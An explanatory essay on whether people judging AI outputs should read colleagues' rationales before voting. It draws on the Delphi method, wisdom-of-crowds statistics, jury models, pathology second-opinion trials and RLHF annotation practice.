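# Should human overseers see each other's reasons before judging AI outputs?

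## What does it mean for overseers to share their reasons?

An overseer is a person who examines what an artificial intelligence (AI) system has produced and decides whether it is acceptable. This decision is a verdict, which may be a label such as "accurate", a score, a preference for one answer over another, or a pass or fail. A rationale is the reason an overseer gives for a verdict, in writing or aloud. Several overseers often judge the same output, and whoever organises their work has to decide how much each of them learns about what the others think, and when. A colleague's rationale can draw attention to an error that everyone else missed, but it can also lead several people into the same mistake, making their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

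### Who judges AI outputs, and why several people judge one

Many verdicts are used to train models. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, annotators, the overseers who label data, rank a model's possible outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if more than one annotator has ranked an output, the developer aggregates the rankings, for instance by majority rule. Third, the developer uses the combined rankings to train a separate reward model to score any output. Fourth, the developer uses those scores to adjust the original model. If most annotators share a mistake, the reward model can learn it and apply it to outputs they never saw.

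Some annotators already get input from others while they work. While OpenAI was building InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, its researchers used a shared chat room to answer annotators' questions about edge cases. Coyne sees no conflict there, since OpenAI wanted annotators to apply the researchers' own preferences. Anthropic mostly let its annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but it also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. Coyne thinks the channel diluted the annotators' judgement with the researchers', though the work may have required it.

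Other verdicts are about what a system can do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on work from 44 occupations, asked professionals to rank unlabelled work by people and by AI. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the graders wrote detailed justifications. They agreed with each other 71% of the time. In safety evaluation, the verdict may be a number. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites studies in which experts turn a model's scores on hacking tests into estimates of risk. A developer can weigh these estimates when deciding whether to release the model.

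The simplest reason to ask several people is that individuals make mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had 475 online participants fact-check 1,918 sentences from an AI system's answers. Single ratings matched the reference label 75.1% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of about five or six ratings per sentence. Voting helps most when judges' errors are independent, meaning that knowing one judge got an item wrong doesn't help predict whether another did.

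Extra judges cost money, so some projects add them only after a disagreement. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a benchmark on false or unsupported statements in AI answers, whose first round began with two annotators per sample. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four then agreed, another two did. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) assigned AI-written university-level proofs to two independent experts where they could and had a third settle disagreements. Instead of adding judges, an organiser could let the two who disagree read each other's rationales. This costs less and may resolve the disagreement, but it provides no new independent judgment.

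### Five reviewers and one long answer

Suppose five reviewers must each decide whether an AI system's twelve-page answer to a technical question contains a serious error. Four of them find nothing. The fifth looks up a published theorem that one step relies on and finds that it does not apply to this case. If the five vote without any contact, the answer passes by four to one. If the other four read the fifth reviewer's note before they vote, they can check the theorem themselves and correctly reject the answer.

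The fifth reviewer could instead have misread the theorem and written an equally confident note. If the other four are busy and accept it without opening the source, all five will reject a sound answer, and anyone who sees only the vote count will think the case was clear.

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, faced much the same task in June 2026. It collected 39 AI-written solutions to ten research problems and recruited 30 specialists to referee them, two or three to a solution (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, *First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). The referees met at Harvard for two days and did not know which system had written each solution. They could ask each other mathematical questions only for clarification, and were told to make their own judgements. An editorial board read their reports and issued one decision per solution.

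One error they caught closely resembles the one on page nine. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning outside a mathematically negligible set of exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would find this error hard to isolate; all three referees recommended rejection. In another case, a referee marked a step in a geometry proof as unclear, but further analysis showed that it followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. A colleague who knew the formula could have resolved the objection in a sentence.

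### The choices hidden in "seeing the others' reasons"

An organiser who wants the five reviewers to look at each other's reasons first has to decide when they will see them. The reviewers could receive their colleagues' notes together with the answer, before forming their own views. Or each could record a first verdict alone, then read the notes and give a revised verdict. A procedure that starts with a private verdict is blind-first. *EduPanel* (2026) used one to study how experts work with an AI judge. Twelve experts from universities in Taiwan scored twelve teaching videos on ten dimensions, then saw the AI's score and rationale for each and could revise their own scores. The experimenters had planted some wrong AI scores, at least two points off the original, to see whether the experts would notice. Keeping the blind scores also let the experimenters calculate a human consensus that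 the AI had not influenced.

Reviewers may see a colleague's verdict, the reason for it, or both. "Three of your colleagues failed this answer" gives only a verdict, which a reader can follow or resist but not check. A reader could check "The theorem cited on page nine assumes a bounded domain", which gives a reason without stating a verdict. The separation is imperfect, since a note describing a serious error reveals how its writer voted. A rationale also has parts that can be shared separately. Gonzalez and colleagues recruited graders who supplied a score, a justification and a marked-up copy showing where each error was, and an organiser could pass on any of these without the rest. Jain and colleagues tried ten forms of AI help for fact-checkers, varying whether people saw search results, selected quotations, the AI's reasoning, its label and its confidence.

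Overseers may share their notes with or without their names. Names let readers give more weight to the specialist in the relevant field, and also to whoever is senior. An unsigned note can still reveal who wrote it. One First Proof referee, complaining that a solution cited other papers on the subject but not the referee's own, wrote that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". Overseers can also share reasons by talking, though people talking in a room are rarely anonymous. Talking allows quick follow-up questions, while writing leaves a record and gives no advantage to the person who talks most.

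Five reviewers can read all of each other's notes, but in a group of fifty someone has to summarise them, and the summary can hide the one that matters. For example, "most reviewers found no serious error, though one raised a concern about a citation" is accurate but nearly useless. The reasons may also come from an AI system instead of a colleague, as in *EduPanel*. An AI can easily write a fluent rationale for every item, so a panel may see far more rationales than it would from colleagues.

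*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) adds further variables, including group size, the number of chances to revise, how heavily a facilitator intervenes, and whether the instructions ask people to think about why they might be wrong. None of these choices requires the panel to agree, and the five reviewers can still vote separately after reading everything their colleagues wrote.

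### The Delphi method

The Delphi method collects expert judgement through repeated anonymous questionnaires. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer introduced its central idea in 1953 at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, and published an account in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963). Their seven experts answered five questionnaires, roughly a week apart, on questions including how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three defining features. Participants answer anonymously, which weakens the influence of dominant individuals. A coordinator controls the feedback by sending participants a summary of each round's answers before the next begins, which keeps out irrelevant talk. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median of the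 final individual answers, so nobody has to give in for the group to reach a result.

Sharing reasons is an optional part of the Delphi method. Brown (1968), in *Delphi Process*, describes a version that uses reasons fully, in which experts estimate the world's population in the year 2000. Experts first give a number. They then see the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, revise if they wish, and state their reasons. In the third round they read a summary of the arguments for high and low figures and say which ones they find unconvincing. In the fourth they read the counter-arguments and give a final number. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, describes asking only those outside the middle half to defend or re-evaluate their answers, which puts the burden of explanation on the dissenters. In many of RAND's later experiments, participants saw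 only the median and quartiles. A finding about "Delphi" may therefore concern shared numbers, shared arguments or both.

The method is relevant to AI oversight because RAND's experiments varied several of these choices on questions with known answers. Dalkey asked university students questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but could make informed estimates, which the experimenters could check. The experiments compared groups that received feedback between rounds with groups that simply answered again, and groups that used questionnaires with groups that talked face to face. Known answers matter because convergence, the narrowing of differences from one round to the next, can move a group towards the truth or away from it. Without them, experimenters could not distinguish success from false consensus, which is agreement that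 comes from influence without matching accuracy.

Dalkey notes that none of RAND's experiments fed back "hard information"; participants received only further opinions. So the experiments didn't test feedback like the note about page nine, which tells the other reviewers where to look and what they should find there.

### Three kinds of item

Whether sharing reasons helps probably depends on what the overseers are judging. Some items contain a flaw that one person can point out and another can check. In First Proof, a solution to a geometry problem relied on a "Quoted Theorem" attributed to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper, but that paper contains no such statement. If one referee reported this, others could confirm it by opening the paper, however many of them had missed it. The danger is that some would accept the report without checking.

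Other items call for an overall estimate under uncertainty, such as the chance that a new model would help someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Reasons are still informative here, but no single one settles the question. Dalkey called judgments like these "opinion", between well-confirmed knowledge and speculation, and meant Delphi for them. There may be nothing to check the result against. In *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (2026), senior software engineers ranked pieces of code by how easy they are to understand, over three Delphi rounds with anonymised summaries in between. The study used their ranking as its approximation of the truth. This is reasonable when no better standard exists, but the engineers' agreement does not prove that they were right.

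The remaining items depend on values or taste, such as whether a joke is offensive or which of two correct answers reads better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that the usual RLHF procedure assumes that combining conflicting verdicts recovers a true signal. But some annotators may have no settled preference to report, and reading a colleague's rationale could give them one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguity, subjective interpretation and plural values among the sources of disagreement that a developer should not treat as noise. If the developer wants to measure how opinion divides in a population, annotators who persuade each other will distort the result.

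There is still a case for sharing reasons, because people in one group may see a harm that outsiders overlook, and outsiders can learn about it from their reasons. Dalkey thought Delphi might suit value judgements if they behaved like estimates of something, and proposed three tests of this, one of which was convergence after feedback. That test is weak on its own, since people who merely conform also converge. Coyne makes a more useful distinction based on what the verdicts are for. Agreement is a good sign when annotators give evidence about a fact, but there is no particular reason to expect or want it when they represent the public.

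A single output often mixes all three. Reviewers can check whether the theorem on page nine applies, but they have to estimate how much of the answer holds without it, and whether the explanation is clear enough is partly a matter of taste. First Proof's organisers separated these by rule. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be rated below "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. If a solution had a real mathematical gap, the referee had to ask whether a competent mathematician could so surely repair it that nobody would need to review the repair. Coyne similarly recommends splitting the annotation of training data into distinct dimensions and choosing a procedure for each.

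## What is lost when judges influence each other, and what can reasons add?

Suppose five reviewers score an AI system's answer from 0 to 100, and a perfect judge would give it 60. Working alone, they give 40, 50, 70, 80 and 90. Their mean is 66, which is closer to 60 than any of the five scores, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the reviewers influence each other, their errors may no longer cancel in this way.

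### Diversity and error

If we measure error as the squared distance from the truth, every set of scores obeys a simple identity:

group error = average individual error − diversity

Group error is the squared error of the mean score. Average individual error is the mean of the reviewers' own squared errors, and diversity is the variance of their scores, meaning the average squared distance from their mean. With xᵢ for each score, x̄ for the mean, θ for the truth and n for the number of reviewers:

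(x̄ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

For the five reviewers, this gives 36 = 380 − 344. The identity is algebraic, so it holds whether or not the reviewers have talked.

Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) point out in *The Crowd Classification Problem* that a group must get worse as its members become more alike only if average individual error stays the same, a condition people often overlook. Exchange between members usually changes individual error too, so the result depends on whether that error or the group's diversity falls further.

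| What happens | Scores | Average individual error | Diversity | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exchange | 40, 50, 70, 80, 90 | 380 | 344 | 36 |
| Everyone adopts the mean | 66, 66, 66, 66, 66 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Everyone moves halfway to a colleague's 80 | 60, 65, 75, 80, 85 | 255 | 86 | 169 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the truth | 50, 55, 65, 70, 75 | 95 | 86 | 9 |

If the judges all adopt the mean, they lose all their diversity, but the group's score gets no worse. In the last two rows, diversity falls by the same amount, but the group error rises to 169 in one and drops to 9 in the other. An organiser who doesn't know the right score can see only the diversity column, so they can't tell these two cases apart.

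When everyone moves towards the colleague's 80, the reviewers become more accurate on average, but the panel becomes less accurate. Something similar happened on Estimize, a website where professionals and amateurs forecast company earnings. Da and Huang, in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, found that users who viewed more public information, including other users' forecasts, put less weight on their private information. Their own forecasts improved but the average forecast got worse, so an organiser who tracked only individual accuracy would have concluded that sharing helped. According to WashU Olin's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the crowd's average beat the Wall Street consensus nearly 57% of the time when users could see each other's estimates, and 64% when they could not.

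### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

Influence can also make people's errors correlated, so that when one reviewer scores too high, the others tend to as well. Suppose each judge's error averages zero over many items and has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean of n judgements is then

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The variance of the mean is the sum of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², divided by n². With five judges, it is 0.2σ² when ρ = 0 and 0.6σ², three times as much, when ρ = 0.5. Five judges with ρ = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to only 1.67 uncorrelated ones. Recruiting more people barely helps, since even a hundred judges with ρ = 0.5 do slightly worse than two uncorrelated judges.

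If exchange raises the correlation between reviewers' errors from 0 to 0.5, each reviewer's error variance has to fall by more than two-thirds for the panel's average to become more accurate. A note that exposes a real flaw might reduce it that much, but a list of the others' scores probably won't. The formula also covers only errors that average out. If every reviewer scores ten points too high, the mean will be ten points too high however many reviewers there are.

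Influence can help without adding new facts if it shifts weight to the people who know most. *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks* (Tian, Wang and Bullo, 2022) models people who start with independent, unbiased estimates and then move towards weighted averages of each other's. The group improves if accurate people get more weight, but not too much. For example, if a specialist has an error variance of 1 and four generalists each have a variance of 4, an equal-weighted mean has a variance of 0.68. Giving the specialist half the weight and splitting the rest equally cuts the variance to 0.5, the lowest possible, but giving the specialist all the weight raises it to 1. If everyone is equally accurate, this kind of influence can't improve on the equal-weighted mean.

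*When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2020) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. The effect of interaction also depended on the first estimates: groups were more likely to improve when these had a long tail of extreme guesses. A few such guesses can pull a simple mean far from the truth, and giving some people more influence can reduce that error. Taking the median of the first verdicts would give some of the same protection without any exchange.

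### Majority votes and shared blind spots

Panels usually decide pass/fail verdicts by counting votes. Suppose five reviewers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which happens about 84% of the time (31% for exactly three, 36% for four and 17% for five).

Now suppose the reviewers exchange views before voting, and this lifts each of them to 80% but makes all their errors identical. Five identical votes carry no more information than one, so the panel is right 80% of the time, which is worse than before even though each reviewer has improved. If they had reached 80% and kept their errors independent, the majority would have been right 94% of the time. Real exchanges will mostly fall between these extremes.

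The vote count also stops being a guide to confidence. Five independent reviewers with 70% accuracy agree unanimously on only about 17% of items, but when they do, they are right 98.6% of the time. Reviewers with identical errors are unanimous on every item and right on 80%. Someone used to trusting unanimous votes from the independent panel would badly overrate unanimous votes from the second panel.

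Independence doesn't help when most reviewers miss the same thing. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five is right about 32% of the time, and adding more reviewers lowers that chance further. In the Marquis de Condorcet's classical jury model, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows, but the model assumes that jurors are competent as well as independent. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that even the independence assumption often fails, because jurors commonly judge the same evidence. Evidence that misleads one juror will tend to mislead the rest, even if they never speak.

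This can greatly reduce the benefit of voting. Suppose 60% of answers are easy to judge and the rest contain subtle errors. Each reviewer is right 90% of the time on the easy answers and 40% of the time on the hard ones, so their average accuracy is still 70%. But the majority is right on 99% of the easy answers and 32% of the hard ones, or about 72% overall, so voting adds two percentage points instead of fourteen.

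Google DeepMind's fact-checking study shows a similar shortfall. Voting raised accuracy only from 75.1% to 80.6%. Majorities of five would have reached about 90% if errors had been independent and accuracy had been the same on every sentence. Many raters probably misjudged the same sentences. More blind votes on those sentences would only have confirmed the mistake, but a rater who had found the decisive source could have corrected it by telling the others.

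### The crowd classification problem

Sharing only votes is much less useful. Exchange tends to enlarge a group's initial majority, whether it is right or wrong, which Becker, Guilbeault and Smith call the "crowd classification problem". People in the minority have more reason to switch than people who see that most others agree with them. If 20% of the minority and 5% of the majority switch in each round, a large group that starts at 60–40 drifts towards 80–20. Numerical scores can converge on a compromise, but a pass-or-fail vote has no middle option.

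When people influence each other, those who start out right hold firmer than those who start out wrong. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 21% of participants who started out wrong changed their answers, compared with 13% of those who started out right. A difference like this pulls the mean of numerical estimates towards the truth, but it is usually too weak to overturn a wrong majority in a vote, because even a doubtful member of the majority is less likely to switch than a confident member of the minority.

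In the model, a minority can still prevail if the average dissenter's influence, divided by the average majority member's, exceeds the ratio of majority to minority. The lone reviewer who found the misapplied theorem on page nine, facing four colleagues, would need more than four times their average influence. An unexplained "fail" will rarely give a reviewer that much influence, but a reason that the others can check might.

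The experiment used 60 groups of 20 people, recruited online. Each group answered one question about a quantity, such as whether the share of Americans who think science and technology improve our lives is above or below 60%. Participants first answered alone, then saw the others' votes and could revise twice. Of the 33 groups that began with a correct majority, 27 gained correct votes and none lost any. Of the 26 that began with an incorrect majority, 17 lost correct votes and only four gained any. In one group, support for the wrong answer rose from 53% to 74%.

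Three of those four recoveries were on a question about Coca-Cola's market value. Becker and colleagues suspect that participants had time to look up the answer. If they did, these groups recovered because they got new evidence.

The problem remains when people discuss numbers and then vote. Suppose a developer fails any model that makes unsupported claims in more than 10% of its answers, and the true rate for one model is 14%. Five reviewers estimate the rate at 2%, 4%, 6%, 11% and 17%. Their mean is 8%, and two of them would vote to fail the model. After comparing estimates, they move to 6%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 15%. Their mean rises to 9%, closer to the truth, but only one of them would vote to fail. The reviewer who started at 11% moved towards the others and fell below the 10% threshold, while the three lower estimates rose but didn't reach it.

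Becker and colleagues found a real case in data from an earlier experiment, in which a group estimated the calories in a 729-calorie meal. At first, 74% of the estimates were below 600, and the mean was 435. After people saw each other's estimates, the mean improved to 466, but 84% of the estimates were below 600.

Their model predicts that the majority will grow unless the threshold lies between the group's initial median and its final mean. To test this, they reanalysed three experiments on numerical estimates and worked out how participants would have voted at a wide range of thresholds. The prediction was right in 76% to 84% of cases, depending on the experiment. Only 21% of estimates lay in the range where the model predicts that the majority will shrink. The mean, by contrast, became more accurate in 55% to 72% of trials. One experiment that let participants discuss their estimates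 by text chat showed the same pattern. These votes are hypothetical, since the participants gave only numbers, and no real policy fixed the thresholds.

A bigger majority doesn't by itself change a pass/fail decision. If four of five reviewers were going to pass a flawed answer anyway, it gets through whether or not the fifth agrees. The harm comes when someone relies on the size of the majority. Some of the benchmark projects in the previous section call in extra annotators only after a disagreement, and letting people compare votes first could remove the disagreement that would have brought those annotators in. A developer may also take unanimity as a reason to stop checking.

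Becker and colleagues recommend that organisations that have to vote collect the votes independently. When a vote isn't required, they prefer averaging numerical estimates, which preserves information about how close the decision was. In the example of unsupported claims, a mean of 9% still wrongly passes the model, but is close enough to the limit to justify a second look. Where people can't avoid talking, they suggest sharing facts but keeping estimates and votes private. They accept that a good argument can let a minority win, but expect this to be rare, citing research on juries in which the initial majority usually prevailed.

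### What verdicts leave out

A verdict doesn't show what evidence the reviewer used. Suppose five reviewers start from even odds, and each concludes that an answer is 80% likely to be flawed. If all five are relying on the same suspicious footnote, the panel has one piece of evidence and should stay at 80%. If each has found a different, unrelated sign of trouble, the panel should multiply the five odds of 4 to 1 together, which gives 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. The five verdicts are the same in both cases, so the reviewers need each other's reasons to know which case they are in.

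*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) gives an extreme example of what beliefs can conceal. Alice and Bob each flip a coin in private and estimate the chance that the two results differ. Both say 50%. They could repeat their estimates forever without learning anything, but they would know the answer if they told each other what they had seen. This false consensus involves no pressure to conform. The same thing can happen when people review an AI output. One reviewer may know that a theorem used in the answer requires a bounded domain, while another has noticed that the domain is unbounded. Neither sees a problem alone, but together they can show that the step using the theorem fails.

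Kong and Schoenebeck also prove that ideally rational people can pool everything they know by exchanging beliefs alone, if their information is independent given the true outcome. Overseers who read the same answer and consult the same sources are unlikely to meet that condition.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, identify three ways voting misuses evidence that is scattered among voters. It overcounts evidence that many voters hold, it gives well-informed and poorly informed voters equal weight, and it misses conclusions that follow only from combining what different people know. In their model, each voter adds up the evidence they have and votes accordingly.

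Suppose three reviewers vote on an answer without seeing each other's reasons. Each fact has a positive value if it favours passing the answer and a negative value if it favours failing it. Reviewer A knows one fact worth +2. B knows the same fact and another worth −1, and C knows a third worth −2. A and B vote to pass and C votes to fail, so the answer passes because the favourable fact is counted twice. The three facts add up to −1, so if all the reviewers had known all of them, they would all have voted to fail.

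Partial sharing can do the opposite. Suppose A and B each hold a private fact worth −2 and C holds one worth +3. The total is again −1, and a blind vote correctly fails the answer by two to one. If only C's fact is easy to put into words, A and B add it to what they know, both reach +1, and the panel passes the answer unanimously. No one has misread anything or given in to pressure. Dietrich and Spiekermann find that deliberation can lower a majority's accuracy when some evidence is much easier to share or absorb than the rest, when people share little but absorb readily, and when their initial evidence didn't overlap. This is a risk for review panels because a broken citation is much easier to explain than a specialist's sense that a proof's approach is wrong.

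Sharing reasons also relies on readers being able to tell good ones from bad. In an experiment reported in *Explanations* (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2024), participants answered 15 financial questions, then learned another person's answer and could change their own. On some questions they also heard that person's recorded explanation. Seeing the answer alone raised accuracy from 55.4% to 59.5%, while hearing the explanation as well raised it from 55.2% to 62.7%.

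The whole advantage of explanations came from people who started out wrong. When given a correct answer, 42.8% of them switched to it without an explanation and 55.8% with one. Among people who started out right and were given a wrong answer, about 23% switched to it whether or not it came with an explanation. So explanations helped correct answers spread but did not make people less likely to adopt wrong ones. The speakers were paid to help their listeners answer correctly, and people or AI systems trying to persuade may produce better explanations for wrong answers. Telling listeners how confident the speaker was did not have the same benefit, which suggests that the content of the explanations mattered.

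### Paying people to explain themselves

Writing a good rationale takes time, and an overseer whose verdict counts the same without one may not bother. To address this, Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, propose a payment scheme called a deliberation mechanism. It is based on a model in which each expert has small pieces of information, some of which other experts may also have. A rationale reveals these pieces, while a stated belief reveals only what they add up to, so an expert who reads earlier rationales can count only the pieces that haven't already been reported.

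To measure the benefit, Srinivasan and colleagues make strong assumptions. The question has two possible answers, and everyone initially agrees on how likely each one is. Each expert's evidence is normally distributed and equally strong on average, and any two experts share the same proportion ρ of their information. Everyone updates perfectly by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence.

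Under these assumptions, the beliefs of t experts are worth those of t/[1 + (t − 1)ρ] independent experts, the same correction for overlap as in the formula for correlated errors. If experts share half their information and report only beliefs, five of them are worth 1.67 independent experts, and no number of them would be worth more than two. If they also give rationales, five are worth between 1.94 and 3, depending on how quickly later experts run out of new things to say. Rationales add nothing if the experts share all or none of their information, because readers then know how much overlap to allow for.

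In the mechanism, experts arrive one at a time and read all earlier reports. Each then reports a belief, with or without a rationale, to a supervisor, who updates a public forecast. Once the truth is known, the mechanism pays each expert according to how much their report improved the forecast. The payment uses a logarithmic score, which rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. Suppose a report moves the supervisor from 50% to 80% confidence that an answer is flawed. The expert earns ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47 units, if the answer is flawed, and loses ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92 units, if it is sound.

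This rewards honest beliefs but not explanations. A supervisor who trusts the experts will adopt the latest expert's belief with or without a rationale, so the expert gains nothing by writing one. But the supervisor also earns more for accurate forecasts, and would do better if everyone explained themselves, because each expert could then build more accurately on the earlier ones. The supervisor can solve this by committing in advance to ignore any report without a rationale. If the payments are large enough to cover the effort, honest beliefs and honest rationales then form an equilibrium, meaning that no one can gain by changing only their own behavior.

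The incentive to be honest is weaker for rationales than for beliefs. An expert who gives an honest belief could attach any rationale that supports it and earn the same amount. For example, an expert who failed an answer on a hunch could cite a plausible but unrelated flaw. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest also paying experts according to how well the supervisor later forecasts, since a misleading rationale would harm the experts who build on it.

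AI oversight poses a further difficulty because the truth about an output may never be known. Srinivasan and colleagues sketch a version that stops at random and pays each expert for moving the forecast towards its final value. They argue that if it is likely to run for long enough, an expert has little hope of misleading everyone who comes later. That depends on later experts noticing and correcting bad reasons, which the listeners in the financial experiment often failed to do. Srinivasan and colleagues have not yet tested the mechanism on people. It also rules out blind-first verdicts, since every expert after the first reads the earlier reports before giving a view.

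## What happens if people read a colleague's view before forming their own?

Srinivasan and colleagues' payment scheme does not require reviewers to reach a verdict before seeing anyone else's. Many programmers already review code without that step, because common code-review tools show each reviewer's comments to the others immediately. Scientific referees, by contrast, usually write their first reports alone. If seeing a colleague's view first does no harm, requiring independent first verdicts only adds work.

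### How an earlier view could distort a review

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number the person has just seen. *Assimilation to External Cues* reviews it alongside advice taking, since a random number and another person's estimate can both have this effect. Anchored reviewers would give higher scores after seeing a high score and lower scores after seeing a low one. This shift doesn't prove bias, because a competent colleague's score is evidence and deserves some weight. It becomes a problem when reviewers move further than the colleague's accuracy justifies.

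Psychologists disagree about what causes anchoring. One explanation is that people start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon. If so, people with less time should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues could not confirm this prediction in four studies with 898 participants, reported in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, so giving reviewers more time may not protect them from anchoring.

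Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for, and favour, information that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who has read a colleague's claim that page nine of a twelve-page output contains an error may search that page for support and skim the other eleven. Such reviewers would still report the flaw their colleague found, but would miss unrelated flaws more often than reviewers who had not seen the colleague's view.

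A reviewer may also do less work, trusting that a colleague has already checked. Reviews would then be shorter, report fewer new flaws of any kind and more often copy the colleague's verdict exactly. Anchoring, confirmation bias and reduced effort all increase agreement, so an organiser who records only verdicts can't tell them apart. Recording review times and the location of each reported flaw would help distinguish them, as would planting errors in some of the notes.

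### Second opinions in pathology

Pathologists often know the first diagnosis when they give a second opinion. *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues, 2022) tested in a randomised trial whether this influences their judgement. Each of 149 specialists sorted 18 skin biopsies into five classes, from benign to invasive melanoma. At least a year later, they classified the same biopsies again without knowing they had seen them before. For a random subset, they also saw another specialist's diagnosis, without the reasons for it, which was always either more severe or less severe than their own earlier one. For the rest, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available.

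Participants were 1.52 times as likely to raise their diagnosis when they saw a more severe one as when they saw none, and 1.38 times as likely to lower it when they saw a less severe one. Before the trial, 31% had said that first opinions did not influence them. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that this group was 1.29 times as likely to raise a diagnosis, compared with 1.64 times for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant. Overseers may therefore be unable to ignore a colleague's verdict even if they promise to.

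Earlier diagnoses also drew participants away from correct answers. Participants who were right the first time were 1.96 times as likely to raise their diagnosis after seeing a more severe one, compared with 1.46 times for those who were wrong. The larger ratio doesn't mean that being right made people easier to sway, because those participants may rarely have changed their minds without prompting, and a small absolute increase would then produce a large ratio.

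The trial can't show whether seeing earlier diagnoses does more harm than good, because the diagnosis shown always differed from the participant's own and so was wrong whenever the participant had been right. In ordinary work, many first opinions are correct. UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?* reports Elmore's advice to hide the first opinion "if the goal is to obtain an independent diagnostic opinion".

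Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, compared the accuracy of whole panels on 100 biopsies, using three experts' consensus as the correct answer. In the blind panels, three specialists worked independently. In the sequential panels, the second reader saw the first diagnosis and the third reader saw both earlier ones. Again, they saw only each diagnosis and a statement that an experienced specialist had made it, without any reasons. A panel's diagnosis was the class that at least two readers chose, or the middle one if all three differed.

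| | Blind panels | Sequential panels |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's diagnosis correct | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three readers agreed | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agreed, among wrong panels only | 19.0% | 29.9% |
| All three readers differed | 9.4% | 4.6% |

Single readers were right 65.3% of the time, and both kinds of panel beat them by almost the same amount. Real first opinions are right more often than wrong, so their influence can correct some mistakes while spreading others.

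An organiser could learn less from disagreement when readers saw a colleague's view first. Suppose a hospital rechecks every case on which the three readers are not unanimous. It would recheck 81% of the wrong diagnoses from blind panels, but only 70% of those from sequential panels. It would also recheck fewer cases overall with sequential panels, about 40% instead of 50%. Since roughly half of the rechecked diagnoses would be wrong under either system, seeing a colleague's view first saves work here by leaving more errors unexamined.

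Some of those errors can be serious. For one advanced melanoma, seven of 16 sequential panels gave a diagnosis at least two classes too mild, and two of those seven were unanimous. Third readers were also 0.56 points more confident on a six-point scale when they agreed with both earlier readers. Easy cases would produce both agreement and confidence, but Kerr and colleagues found the same tendency when the diagnosis was wrong. One weakness is that the blind and sequential readings came from separate groups of pathologists, who had similar backgrounds but were not randomly assigned.

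### Pairs who talk before they estimate

When two people discuss a question, they share both their verdicts and their reasons. In *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2018) compared pairs' joint estimates with the average of two people's independent estimates. Discussion "greatly harmed accuracy" if the partners had not made separate estimates first, because it limited the range of answers they considered.

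When the partners did estimate separately first, discussion beat averaging if the answer could lie anywhere in a wide range, because it helped people catch very large errors. If the range had natural limits, discussion did about as well as averaging. A score from 0 to 100 has such limits, so two overseers who have each scored an answer may gain little accuracy by discussing it rather than averaging their scores. They might gain more when estimating something open-ended, such as how many hours of expert work a model could replace.

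In an experiment by Minson and Mueller (2013), pairs who talked without first committing to individual estimates were off by 40.4 percentage points on average, compared with 34.4 for the average of two independent people's estimates. They also calculated how much weight a pair's joint estimate deserved relative to one other person's. Two independent judgements would have deserved two-thirds of the weight, but the pair's estimate deserved only 47.1%, which was not significantly different from half. The joint estimate of two people who talked too early was therefore worth about as much as one person's estimate.

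Some evidence also suggests that forming a view first can make people's final judgments less accurate. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 students to estimate the calories in 20 foods. One group gave their own estimates, saw five other people's and could then revise. A "blindfolded" group saw six other people's estimates without learning what the food was. The blindfolded students were off by 66 calories on average, compared with 76 for those who had started with their own estimates. The students who gave their own estimates first kept them unchanged 52.5% of the time.

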